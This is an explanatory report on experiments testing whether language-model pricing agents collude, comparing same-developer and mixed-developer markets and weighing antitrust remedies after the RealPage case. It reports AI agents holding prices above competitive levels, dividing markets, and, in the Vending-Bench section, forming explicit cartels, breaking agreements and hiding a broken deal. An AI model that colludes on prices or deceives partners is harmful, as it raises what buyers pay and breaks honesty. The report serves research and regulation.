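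It is less clear that the agents were right to worry. Fish and colleagues measured how each agent's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous round. With the cautious prompt, when one seller cut its price by 10 cents, its competitor cut by about 1 cent on average in the next round. If the first seller kept its price down, the estimates imply that the competitor would eventually cut by about 2 cents in total. Fish and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. The response was even weaker with the aggressive prompt.

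A response of that size would do little to deter price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925, and one cuts its price to 1.66 and stays there. The competitor would cut only to about 1.87, and the first seller would earn 0.39 a round instead of 0.337. The estimates come from everyday price changes and may understate the reaction to a large cut. But when one seller had the cautious prompt and the other the aggressive one, the aggressive agent charged less and earned more. Prices may therefore stay high more because the agents expect a price cut to start a price war than because they actually retaliate.

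### When copies of one model compete

Sharing a model doesn't lead to high prices in every market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on DeepSeek-R1 different goals and different access to competitors' past prices.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
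| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The short-sighted agents followed their instructions closely, whereas Fish and colleagues' request to prefer earlier profits had almost no effect. The two results are compatible because Fish and colleagues still instructed their agents to seek profits over many periods, which gave the agents a reason to consider the competitor's next move.

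The result for one agent with less market data fits a broader finding by Bichler and colleagues, who compared ways of connecting a language model to a market. In one arrangement, the model receives the full price history, including the competitor's prices, and sets a price every round. In another, it receives a summary of its own results but not the competitor's prices. Every 50 rounds, it assigns a probability to each possible price, and a simple program draws prices from those probabilities.

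In the two-seller market with logit demand, two agents with the first arrangement charged about the monopoly price. With the second, the price index was 0.13. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference by itself, but hiding the competitor's prices roughly halved the index, and so did summarising the history. This may be because agents with less information rarely thought about how the competitor would react, and so had little reason to worry about a price war. When agents saw the full history and the competitor's prices, at least 96 percent of their notes discussed how to deal with the competitor, compared with at most 6 percent when they had only summaries of their own results.

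Having more sellers may protect less against coordinated pricing than Keppo and colleagues' figures suggest. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, four agents with the full price history sold identical products, so each could have won every customer by charging slightly less than the others. From round 74, all four charged the highest price allowed. This was a single run, and when three agents competed in the same market, they kept undercutting one another.

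### One adviser for two sellers

The model stays fixed in all of these experiments. In *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, Cao and Hu (2026) ask what would happen if the provider kept retraining the model on the results of the sellers it advises. The paper first appeared in January 2026 as *LLM Collusion*, and the June revision changed the title but kept the main result.

Two sellers each charge either a high or a low price. The table of their profits lists seller 1's first, and r is a number between 1 and 2 that measures how profitable high prices are.

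| | Seller 2 charges high | Seller 2 charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges high | 2r, 2r | r, 2 + r |
| Seller 1 charges low | 2 + r, r | 2, 2 |

If r is 1.5, each seller earns 3 when both charge the high price and 2 when both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. A seller always earns 0.5 more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, so two sellers acting separately for one round would both choose it.

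Both sellers ask the same model what to charge and follow its advice. In every round, the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, and the mode is the same for both sellers. The propensity, θ, is the probability of the high-price mode. The output fidelity, ρ, is the probability that the advice to a seller matches the mode. Fidelity can be below 1 because language models choose their words partly at random. Cao and Hu also use a lower ρ to represent sellers that sometimes ignore the advice. The chances of each combination are:

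both high: θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)²

both low: θ(1 − ρ)² + (1 − θ)ρ²

one high, one low: 2ρ(1 − ρ)

After a batch of rounds, the provider compares the average profit that followed high-price advice with the average that followed low-price advice. Retraining then raises θ if high-price advice did better and lowers it if high-price advice did worse.

### Why high prices look better than they are

Take r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, and suppose the model starts with no preference, so θ = 0.5. The two sellers then receive the same advice 82 percent of the time. A seller with high-price advice earns on average

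0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1.5 = 2.73

and a seller with low-price advice earns

0.82 × 2 + 0.18 × 3.5 = 2.27

High-price advice appears to be worth 0.46 more, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. But a seller that received high-price advice and charged the low price anyway would have earned 0.82 × 3.5 + 0.18 × 2 = 3.23. The provider leaves this option out of its comparison and credits the high price with profits that depend on the competitor having received the same advice.

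At ρ = 0.75, the sellers receive the same advice only 62.5 percent of the time. The averages become 2.44 after high-price advice and 2.56 after low-price advice, so repeated retraining lowers θ towards zero. Cao and Hu call this outcome competitive pricing, although a quarter of the advice would still be to charge the high price. The output remains noisy even when the model always prefers low prices.

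More generally, if h is the share of advice that is high, the apparent advantage of high-price advice is

2(r − 1) − rρ(1 − ρ) / [h(1 − h)]

This is largest when half the advice is high. If it isn't positive even then, θ can never rise. Setting it to zero at h = 0.5 gives the critical fidelity:

ρc = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

The threshold is about 0.79 for r = 1.5, where the sellers receive the same advice two-thirds of the time. Less agreement is needed when high prices are more profitable, so the threshold falls from about 0.91 for r = 1.2 to 0.67 for r = 1.8.

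Above the threshold, the result depends on the model's starting propensity. With r = 1.5 and ρ = 0.9, a propensity that starts below about 0.08 falls to zero. One that starts higher settles at about 0.92, so the model is in its high-price mode about 92 percent of the time. Because of the noise, each seller receives high-price advice about 84 percent of the time, and both receive it at once about 75 percent of the time. Average profit is 2.84, which gives a collusion index of 0.84.

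The propensity stops short of 1 because low-price advice is very profitable when it is rare. The few sellers that receive it nearly always face a competitor with a high price, and earn 3.5. When high-price advice is rare, the sellers that receive it nearly always face a competitor with a low price and earn little, so a model that starts with a very low propensity never learns to recommend high prices. With perfect fidelity, the sellers always receive the same advice, and the propensity rises to 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1.

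Infrequent retraining makes high prices more likely if the model starts above the lower limit, because averages over many rounds contain less noise. In Cao and Hu's simulations with ρ = 0.85 and a starting propensity of 0.5, 3 of 20 runs ended at high prices when retraining followed every round, compared with all runs when it followed every 64 rounds.

### Why would the advice move together?

The result depends on a mode that changes over time but is always the same for both sellers, and real language models have no obvious equivalent. The model answers each seller's query separately. If it recommended the high price to each seller independently with some fixed probability, a seller could not infer anything from the advice it received about the advice its competitor received. High-price advice would then always look worse than low-price advice by 0.5, and retraining would push prices down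 however strongly the model had favored high prices at first.

The answers would move together only if the sellers' queries shared something that changes over time. Both sellers might mention a coming holiday or a jump in wholesale costs, and one language model would probably respond to the same news in much the same way. This is plausible, but the sellers in Cao and Hu's model send no price history. Cao and Hu acknowledge that a language model that sees each seller's history might give the two sellers different advice, and they leave that case for future work.

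They also warn that firms may raise fidelity by accident when they set a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, close to zero to get consistent answers. But random output may not offer much protection in practice. Fish and colleagues left the temperature at 1, a moderate setting, and still got high prices, perhaps because the notes and price history kept each agent's behavior consistent.

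### Do providers learn from sellers' results?

In Cao and Hu's model, the provider must also train its language model on competing sellers' prices and profits. Current terms for business customers make this less likely than the paper suggests. On its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* page, OpenAI (2026) promises not to train its models on business customers' inputs or outputs by default. This includes data from the API, which other companies' software uses to send queries to a model. A retailer that ran a pricing agent through the API would therefore not contribute its results to training unless it agreed to.

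Cao and Hu support their assumption with the policies of three other providers, but two of these policies mainly concern consumers. Google's Gemini has a setting, on by default for adults, that lets Google train on their conversations. Anthropic made data sharing the default in its consumer terms in August 2025. Such policies might cover a shopkeeper who pastes sales figures into a personal chatbot account. The third example is closer to a business setting. xAI offers developers $150 a month in credits for sharing their data, and a team that joins cannot leave later. Competing sellers would still each have to sign up.

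Even with the data, a provider would still have to compare average profits after high and low recommendations. An agent like Fish and colleagues' sends its prices and profits with every query, so the provider would have the figures it needs. But making that comparison is different from training a model to give answers that users like. Cao and Hu argue that users' behavior provides a similar signal, because sellers keep following advice that works and abandon advice that doesn't. This is possible, but the signal would be much weaker than a record of profits, and their paper does not test the idea on a real model.

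The assumption is more realistic for a company that both advises sellers and observes their sales. Alibaba uses a language model to recommend prices to sellers on Xianyu, its marketplace for second-hand goods. A software company could also build a pricing product on another developer's model and train it further on its clients' results. But that company would be a shared vendor that pools nonpublic data, as RealPage did, and it would matter little that its software was a language model.

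### A shared tendency without shared data

The experiments show that prices can be high even when sellers don't pool their results. The models were not trained on Fish and colleagues' queries, so the agents could not influence each other through the model. Each agent saw only its own sales and profits and the prices that both sellers had posted. The agents did share GPT-4 itself, including whatever it had learned about pricing in training.

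Nobody knows which part of that training leads a model to avoid price wars, because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's behavior to particular documents. Business books and economics papers that explain why price wars are costly are an obvious possibility. How a seller describes the situation may also matter. Cao and Hu cite an experiment by Robinson and Burden in which models cooperated about 98 percent of the time when a game was presented as a real business situation, and 37 percent of the time when the same game was set in an imaginary world.

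Similar models can also harm buyers for reasons unrelated to price wars. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* presents a theory in which consumers do worse as firms' predictions become more closely correlated.

A ban on training with competitors' confidential results would break Cao and Hu's feedback loop, but it would have changed nothing in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Using different providers is also an uncertain remedy. Cao and Hu's June revision predicts that it would make sellers' advice less correlated and so push prices towards the competitive level. But if each agent avoids undercutting because of something it learned from widely available text, agents from other developers may have learned it too. Fish and colleagues later found that models from Anthropic and Google also tended towards supracompetitive prices, to varying degrees.

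## Do agents from different developers coordinate less?

There are good reasons to expect either answer. Suppose two competing hardware stores use the same model. If one store's agent would match a price cut and later return to the old price, the other store's agent probably would too, given similar instructions and a similar history. The agents are also likely to start at similar prices, so they can skip the hardest step in tacit collusion, which is settling on a common price. Agents from different developers may start at different prices and respond differently to the same price cut.

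But prices could also be higher in a market with agents from different developers. In some industries, one firm acts as a price leader. It charges a high price, and the others charge slightly less and sell more. If one developer's model tends to set high prices and another's tends to stay close to the prices it sees, a market with both has a leader and a follower. If all the agents are followers, there may be no agent that pushes prices up.

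### Four developers in one market

Lee ran the most complete test so far, using the cheapest models from four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Lee set each model to reason as little as its developer allows. Each market had four sellers, which saw the last 20 rounds of prices but did not know the demand formula and could not communicate. Lee tested 11 combinations of models. Four used the same model for every seller, six split the sellers evenly between two models, and one gave each seller a different model. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds, and the results come from the last 50 rounds.

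In this market the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The same-provider markets ended up far apart.

| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |

The Claude sellers usually settled on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and stayed there. It helped that every Claude seller in every run opened at 2.50, so their prices matched before they had seen each other do anything. The same was true of the Gemini sellers, which all opened at 3.00. DeepSeek sellers opened at varying prices and cut them more often. In half of their runs, they undercut each other by a cent at a time until prices were near the competitive level.

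The GPT runs had a low index usually because prices were so high that most buyers bought nothing, which reduced profits, and not because of a price war. If all four sellers charge 3.00, about 93 percent of potential buyers buy nothing. Each seller then earns 0.034, less than half the competitive profit of 0.081, so the index is −0.40. Any common price above about 2.71 gives a negative index in this market. In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two others they fell below cost. The agents' written plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

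Gemini sellers sometimes made a similar mistake. In four of their 20 runs, prices got stuck at the opening level of 3.00. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable, cooperative outcome, although they would all have earned several times as much at the monopoly price.

### What happened when Lee mixed the models

The collusion index averaged 0.40 in same-provider markets and 0.31 in mixed ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee concludes that mixing models does not in itself reduce collusion. The table also compares prices, and its last column averages the prices that the same models charged in their own same-provider markets.

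| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Same models, separate markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2.07 |

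In all seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than in the last column. Across all runs, it was 2.08 in same-provider markets and 1.72 in mixed ones. Buyers therefore did better in mixed markets, even though sellers' profits were about the same. Lee also measured consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, on a scale from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price. It averaged 0.17 in same-provider markets and 0.55 in mixed ones.

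The profit index does not show this, mainly because of GPT. The index counts the very high prices in the all-GPT market as an absence of collusion, which lowers the same-provider average. GPT also accounts for most of the difference in prices. This is because GPT sellers tended to stay near the other sellers' prices, and Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged less than GPT sellers did among themselves. Without the markets that included GPT, the average prices are 1.90 in same-provider markets and 1.82 in mixed ones. Lee did not test whether these price differences are statistically significant, and the smaller ones may not be.

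The market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers had the highest index, but buyers paid no more than would be expected from the markets with only one of the models. Claude's lower opening price seems to have kept nearly all the runs from getting stuck at 3.00. The sellers earned more because they charged close to the monopoly price rather than above it.

Whether buyers gain from a mix of agents also depends on which agent the sellers all used before. Four DeepSeek sellers charged 1.51 on average. If two of them had switched to Gemini, buyers would have paid 1.82, so a regulator who encouraged the switch to increase diversity would have raised prices.

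The market with one seller on each model came closest to competition, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. It is the only mixed market whose index remained significantly lower after a correction for the number of comparisons, though on only one of Lee's two tests. Lee's explanation is that a single Gemini seller could not keep prices up against three sellers that started lower. Lee did not test one Gemini seller against three copies of another model, so the experiment cannot show whether the number of developers mattered or only the number of Gemini sellers.

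Mixing providers did not make prices less stable either. In markets without GPT sellers, prices settled in 52 of 60 same-provider runs and 50 of 60 mixed runs. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers, which kept adjusting their prices while the other sellers responded.

### The price leader earned less

When two models shared a market, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers more than Gemini sellers, and all three more than GPT sellers. In the Gemini and DeepSeek market, for example, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. That six-cent difference was enough to give the DeepSeek sellers a collusion index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the Gemini sellers. In the market with one seller on each model, the order was the same except that the Claude seller earned slightly more than the DeepSeek seller.

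This fits the theory of price leadership. Gemini started with a high price, lowered it for about 30 rounds and then mostly held it steady, and its competitors settled just below it. When a competitor undercut a Gemini seller after round 30, the seller lowered its price in the next round only 22 percent of the time. Claude sellers did so 18 percent of the time.

Such weak responses make it doubtful that fear of punishment kept prices high. At the average prices in the Gemini and DeepSeek market, one DeepSeek seller could have earned about 30 percent more in a round by cutting its price to around 1.50, and the two Gemini sellers would probably have done little in response. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because no seller took full advantage of the others. A competitor with better software might have done so.

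### Two sellers that can divide a market

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared same-provider and cross-provider pairs in a different kind of market. Two firms decide how much to make of each of two products, and prices fall as their total output rises. Each firm can make one of the products more cheaply than the other can, so they can avoid competing if each sticks to the product it makes more cheaply.

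The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run on a scale from 0 (no more specialisation than competing firms would show) to 4 (severe market division). They ran each pairing 15 times without rules, 15 times with a written ban on collusion, and 15 times with fines.

| Sellers | No rules | Written ban | Fines |
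|---|---|---|---|
| Both Grok | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Both GPT | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Both Gemini | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT and Gemini | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini and Grok | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok and GPT | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Without rules, same-provider pairs averaged 2.98 and cross-provider pairs averaged 3.22. The gap could be due to chance, given how much the runs varied, but it does not support the idea that sellers with different models divide markets less.

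However, these grades measure how far the firms specialised, not what buyers paid. The experiment builds on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues, in which language models often settled on making about 80 units of the product that was cheaper for them to make and 5 of the other. If both firms do this, they supply 85 units of each product, and the price under the demand formula is 57.50. Competing firms would make about 47 and 27 units, and the price would be 63.33. Firms can therefore divide a market almost completely and still charge less than the competitive price. A high grade may reflect coordination, or only that each firm makes more of the product it can make more cheaply.

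### A written ban and fines

The written ban in both agents' prompts explicitly forbade collusion and market division. It hardly changed the average grade, which fell from 3.10 to 3.02. Grok pairs divided the market less, but GPT pairs divided it more.

Fines worked much better. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote a program that checked the firms' output every round for signs of coordination, such as high concentration or sudden moves in the same direction. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended it for a few rounds. Both agents saw notices about their status in their prompts. The average grade fell to 1.82, and the share of runs with severe market division fell from 50 percent to 6 percent. The fines helped in all six pairings, so it made little difference whether the agents came from one developer or two.

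Some of this success comes from how the experiment measured it. The program fined firms for concentration and specialisation, and the grades measure the same two things. A firm could earn a better grade by spreading its output more evenly, whether or not prices fell. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

A simple instruction had a much larger effect in an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, who used the two-seller market with a competitive price of 1.47. Without the instruction, two GPT-5-mini agents charged 2.31 on average. When their prompt told them to avoid collusion but not how, they charged 1.04, barely more than the cost of 1. The result comes from only five runs, but the change is far too large to be noise.

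The two experiments used nearly the same OpenAI model, so the difference in results is more likely due to the type of market. An agent that sets prices can obey a ban on collusion by charging less. If it chooses quantities instead, it has to recognise that making the product that costs it less to produce may count as dividing the market, even though it has an innocent reason to make that product. Few firms would want a pricing agent that obeys the ban this way, because at a price of 1.04 each seller earns about a tenth of what it would earn under ordinary competition.

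### Differences other than the developer

In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two matched DeepSeek agents raised prices 22 percent above the competitive level. Prices rose almost as much, by 21 percent, when one seller used a version with 32 billion parameters and the other a version with 14 billion. The mismatched pair took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for the matched pair.

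The larger model acted as a leader in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail. It held its price fairly steady while the smaller model tried different prices and gradually moved towards the larger model's. The larger model then settled at 1.75, slightly below the smaller one's 1.80, and so earned more. Leading therefore does not always cost a seller money, although in Lee's markets the sellers that held prices up earned less than their followers.

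Unequal data did more to lower prices, cutting the increase to 7 percent. The seller that could not see its competitor's past prices kept its price at about 1.60, and the other found it could profit by charging 1.55. Two stores that buy the same model but different market data may therefore compete harder than two stores with different models and the same data.

But the size of this effect depends on the model. With GPT-5-mini, unequal data reduced the price increase only from 57 to 42 percent, and pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one reduced it to 36 percent. Even those prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925, so the differences between the agents probably raised the sellers' combined profit even though they lowered prices. The matched agents priced so far above the monopoly level that they would have earned little more than under competition, while the mismatched agents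 lost fewer customers.

Prices were lowest when a language model was paired with a Q-learning program. The increase was 2 percent if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that the Q-learner could not interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. But Q-learners that have trained together lose most of their price increase when paired with any unfamiliar partner, including another Q-learner, so the low prices may have little to do with language models. The figures also slightly exaggerate the contrast, because these runs never settled, and for such runs Keppo and colleagues report the lower of the two sellers' final prices.

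Pairing a language model with simpler software does not always lower prices. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a rule that raises its price a little after every sale and lowers it after every round without one. The products were identical, and the two sellers split the customers if they charged the same price. From round 3 the language model matched the rule's price, so both sellers kept selling and the rule kept raising its price. By round 21 both were charging the highest price allowed, and they stayed there. A different program, which could calculate what every possible price would have earned, stayed just below the language model's price and earned 71 percent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the language model stopped charging its high price.

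Language models took advantage of slower programs in the same way. Bichler and colleagues gave one a summary of its own results and let it revise its pricing every 25 rounds. It earned 71 to 72 percent of the profit against each of four standard learning algorithms, mostly by undercutting them before they learned to charge less. This result is more reliable than those from the two pairings above because the researchers ran each contest ten times.

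### One model, two set-ups

Bichler and colleagues also ran a competition between two sellers that both used Google's Gemini 3 Flash but connected it to the market in different ways. The first seller chose a price each round based on the full history, and the second gave probabilities based on a summary.

When both sellers could see each other's prices, the first charged the highest price allowed in each of the last 100 rounds. The second matched it in two-thirds of those rounds and went one step lower in the rest, taking all the customers when it did. Together they earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit, and the second seller got 66 percent of it.

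Hiding the first seller's prices from the second lowered average prices by more than a quarter but did not make the market competitive. The second seller could still tell from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It raised its price after the first seller did, usually charged less, and earned 71 percent of the profit. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win back customers and then raised it again. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest."

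The roles varied. In another market, one seller received the full history and the other a summary, and each chose a single price. With Gemini, the seller with the summary earned 86 percent of the profit. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and moderate reasoning, the seller with the full history earned 96 percent. When the researchers turned reasoning off, both sellers charged the maximum and split the profit evenly. Each result comes from a single run, so the results show what can happen but not how often. They do show that knowing which company's model each seller uses isn't enough to predict prices.

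### When sameness gets in the way

Copies of one model might be good at colluding on a common high price, since this requires every seller to do the same thing. They might be bad at forms of collusion that require sellers to act differently, such as serving different neighborhoods or taking turns winning contracts.

Experiments with simpler games support this distinction. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), two copies of the same model did well in games that reward matching choices but badly in games that reward different choices, because they tended to pick the same obvious option. Information that the other player was a copy did not help, because it gave neither copy a reason to be the one that chose differently.

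*Theory of Scene* (2026) gives a starker example, in which several identical agents had to choose different targets at the same moment without exchanging messages. With randomness turned off, they never completed the task. They all picked the most obvious target, collided, revised their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one agent the leader and another the follower made no difference, because the labels did not determine which target each agent should choose.

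*The Symmetry Trap*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, proves a related result for learning programs. If the programs start out identical and the game rewards them for choosing differently from each other, learning keeps them identical, and they can end up with an outcome worse for all of them. Small differences in design are not enough to prevent this.

In the market with two products, pairs of agents from the same provider divided the market with little trouble. This may have been easy because each firm had a different cheaper product, so copies of one model could both follow the rule "make what costs you less" and end up with different products. The experiment did not include firms with the same costs, where identical agents might keep choosing the same product and agents from two developers might separate more easily.

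Agents from different developers may still make the same choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested how often pairs of language models gave the same answer without any incentive to match. Even models of different kinds agreed far more often than people, who agreed 14 percent of the time. The pairs that agreed most without an incentive also matched most often when rewarded for matching, and they still matched more than other pairs when rewarded for giving different answers. Two models that set similar prices by default may therefore keep doing so even when one would profit from a different price.

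### Frontier models that can email each other

The most capable models have competed in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI safety testing company Andon Labs in which each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location. The agents can email each other, so their deals are explicit agreements rather than tacit collusion.

In the latest test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that they began coordinating prices after learning that their machines would stand on a busy San Francisco street. All three paid $1.50 for a bottled drink, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell one for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, it charged $2.14 (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch).

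Agents from different developers still made agreements, but they often broke them. According to TechFeed, Andon Labs counted eleven broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. Opus 5 abandoned one agreement with Kimi K3 and did not mention it for a week. It also offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices, which would have made it their supplier as well as their competitor. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

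The published accounts give no comparison with a market in which every seller used the same model, so they don't show that agents from different developers make unreliable partners. Opus 5 broke the most agreements, and three copies of it might have broken even more.

Earlier tests found large differences between models from a single developer. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Anthropic's Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8, also from Anthropic, and GPT 5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and a larger share of them concerned coordination. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined cartels less often than its predecessors. One predecessor, Opus 4.6,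 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Two sellers that use Anthropic models may therefore have less in common than "same provider" implies if one of them has not updated its model.

### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because in both, the models' own tendencies explain more of the results than whether the sellers shared a developer. Lee's four models priced very differently in their own markets, so replacing one with another could change prices a lot. The three models in the two-product market all divided it to a similar extent, so mixing them could change little.

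The number of sellers may also matter. Bracale Syrnikov and Keppo compared pairs of sellers, in which a leader needs only one follower. The clearest sign that using different models helps buyers comes from Lee's market, where four sellers each used a different model and a single seller that cut its price could draw customers from the other three.

All these tests leave out differences that real sellers would have. In Lee's markets, every seller received the same instructions, but real sellers would write their own, and small changes in wording can move prices substantially. Longer runs could also change the results. In a pilot test, Lee's results barely changed between rounds 200 and 300, but some agents in other experiments needed more than 500 rounds to reach the competitive price. Keppo and colleagues stopped a run once the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds,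 so they could have missed a later price war.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the results apply to stronger models. Lee's price leader lost money to its followers because it rarely responded when they undercut it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) found a much stronger response when two sellers both used GPT-5.2. After the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its own by about the same amount in the next round and kept most of the cut in place for at least five more rounds. In 9 of 16 cases, the agent's final notes contained a rule to match a competitor's lower price, at least within some range.

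Matching a price cut is milder than starting a price war, but it can still deter undercutting. In the two-seller market, a seller that cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 gains 0.075 in the first round. If its competitor then matches the cut, the seller earns about 0.045 less per round than it did before the cut, so two rounds of matching more than cancel the gain. DeepSeek's sellers stayed a few cents below Gemini's for 150 rounds, which they could not have done if Gemini's sellers had matched their prices.

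Even so, matching did not reliably produce high prices. Of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions, all in same-provider markets, two settled at cartel-like prices, one settled above the monopoly price, and two settled at low prices. In two others, prices were still falling after 100 rounds. Lee, Bracale Syrnikov and Keppo used small or inexpensive models for their comparisons, so it remains unknown how GPT-5.2 would price against an equally capable model from another developer.

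## Who could detect and stop coordination in each case?

In the RealPage case, one company held its clients' lease data, wrote the rules that turned the data into rents, and could change those rules for every client. Government lawyers could therefore demand one main set of documents and seek commitments from one defendant that would cover the whole product. Coordination is much harder to investigate and stop when sellers run separate programs, because the evidence and the control over pricing are spread among them.

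| Situation | Who holds the records? | Who can change the pricing? | Is there an agreement to prove? | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor pools rivals' data | The vendor, for all its clients | The vendor, for all its clients | Yes, from contracts and what users knew | Separate the data, restrict the software's rules, appoint a monitor |
| Separate copies of one learning algorithm | Each seller, for itself | Each seller | Usually not | Audit each seller's prices |
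| Same-provider market | Each seller; the provider may keep some queries | The provider through the model, each seller through its instructions | Usually not | Test the model against copies of itself, audit sellers |
| Cross-provider market | Each seller; each provider may have a fragment | Each seller; no provider controls the whole market | Usually not | Audits, price screens, platform rules |

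To tell whether two sellers are responding to each other, an investigator needs both sellers' prices, and preferably their sales and costs. RealPage had much of this data in one database. Two shops with separate copies of a learning algorithm each have only their own data, and the algorithm's author may not know that either shop exists. The exception to "usually not" is a group of sellers that agreed with each other to use the same program or settings.

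### How far does a model provider resemble RealPage?

An AI developer may serve many competing sellers, as RealPage did, and can change the model they all use. Such a change can considerably affect how often they collude. In Andon Labs' simulations, Anthropic's Fable 5 formed cartels more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. A seller that switched between these models to get better customer emails might unknowingly change how its pricing agent treats competitors. The developer might not know either, because training the model for another purpose could have changed how it sets prices.

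The resemblance is weaker in other respects. RealPage built its software to set rents, and its training documents explained the purpose of each rule to landlords. A general-purpose model used for pricing also writes code and summarises reports, and perhaps nobody at the developer decided how it should respond to a competitor's price cut. Landlords gave RealPage permission to use their data, and the government alleged that they knew their competitors had done the same. A retailer that sends queries to OpenAI under its standard business terms has no such arrangement.

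RealPage's software also identified each building's competitors, whereas an AI developer may not know which of its customers compete, because many queries come from software companies that serve hundreds of shops. The developer could sometimes identify competitors, because agents like those of Fish and colleagues send their own prices and the competitor's with every query. If two agents compete, the same price history appears in both sets of queries with the roles reversed. But to find such pairs, the developer would have to search its customers' business records, and it would then hold competitors' prices and profits together, much as RealPage did.

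Some developers cannot see how sellers use their models. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download and run. Garra ran the DeepSeek sellers through a separate hosting company, DeepInfra, so DeepSeek did not receive the queries. If those sellers had been real, DeepSeek could not have recalled or corrected the model they were using.

The closest equivalent to RealPage is a vendor that builds a pricing product on another company's model. The vendor writes the instructions, decides which prices each agent sees, and probably knows which of its clients compete. An authority that wants a single company to supervise should usually start with this vendor.

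### Which settlement duties would carry over?

The RealPage settlement separates competitors' current data, limits the data used in training, and puts the company under a monitor. The U.S. Department of Justice said the right limits on data depend on the industry and the facts, so other industries can't simply copy the settlement's numbers.

A ban on using one seller's confidential data in another's recommendations would be easy to apply to a language model but would change little, because the agents in most of the experiments had no such data.

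Limits on training data would matter more if a provider retrained its model on sellers' results, as in Cao and Hu's theory. The settlement's twelve-month delay suits apartments because twelve months is the most common lease length and only about 7 percent of leases are longer. The department treats any lease record at least 16 months old as inactive. An online shop that changes its prices every hour might need a much shorter delay. The settlement's rule against models that distinguish areas smaller than a state has no obvious equivalent for language models, which have no separate location setting that a court could restrict.

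One of the settlement's less noticed terms comes closest to addressing the problem of a shared model. When a building has too little history, RealPage can give it a "synthetic curve," an estimate of demand made without transaction records or nonpublic data. The settlement still restricts competing owners from using the same curve, because the department thought that sharing one could align their prices. The department therefore treated a common rule as a possible harm even when it used no confidential data. Strictly applied, this reasoning would stop two neighboring hardware stores from using the same language model. But the settlement does not apply it strictly even to RealPage's own trained models, and the American Antitrust Institute's question about common pricing rules arises from this gap.

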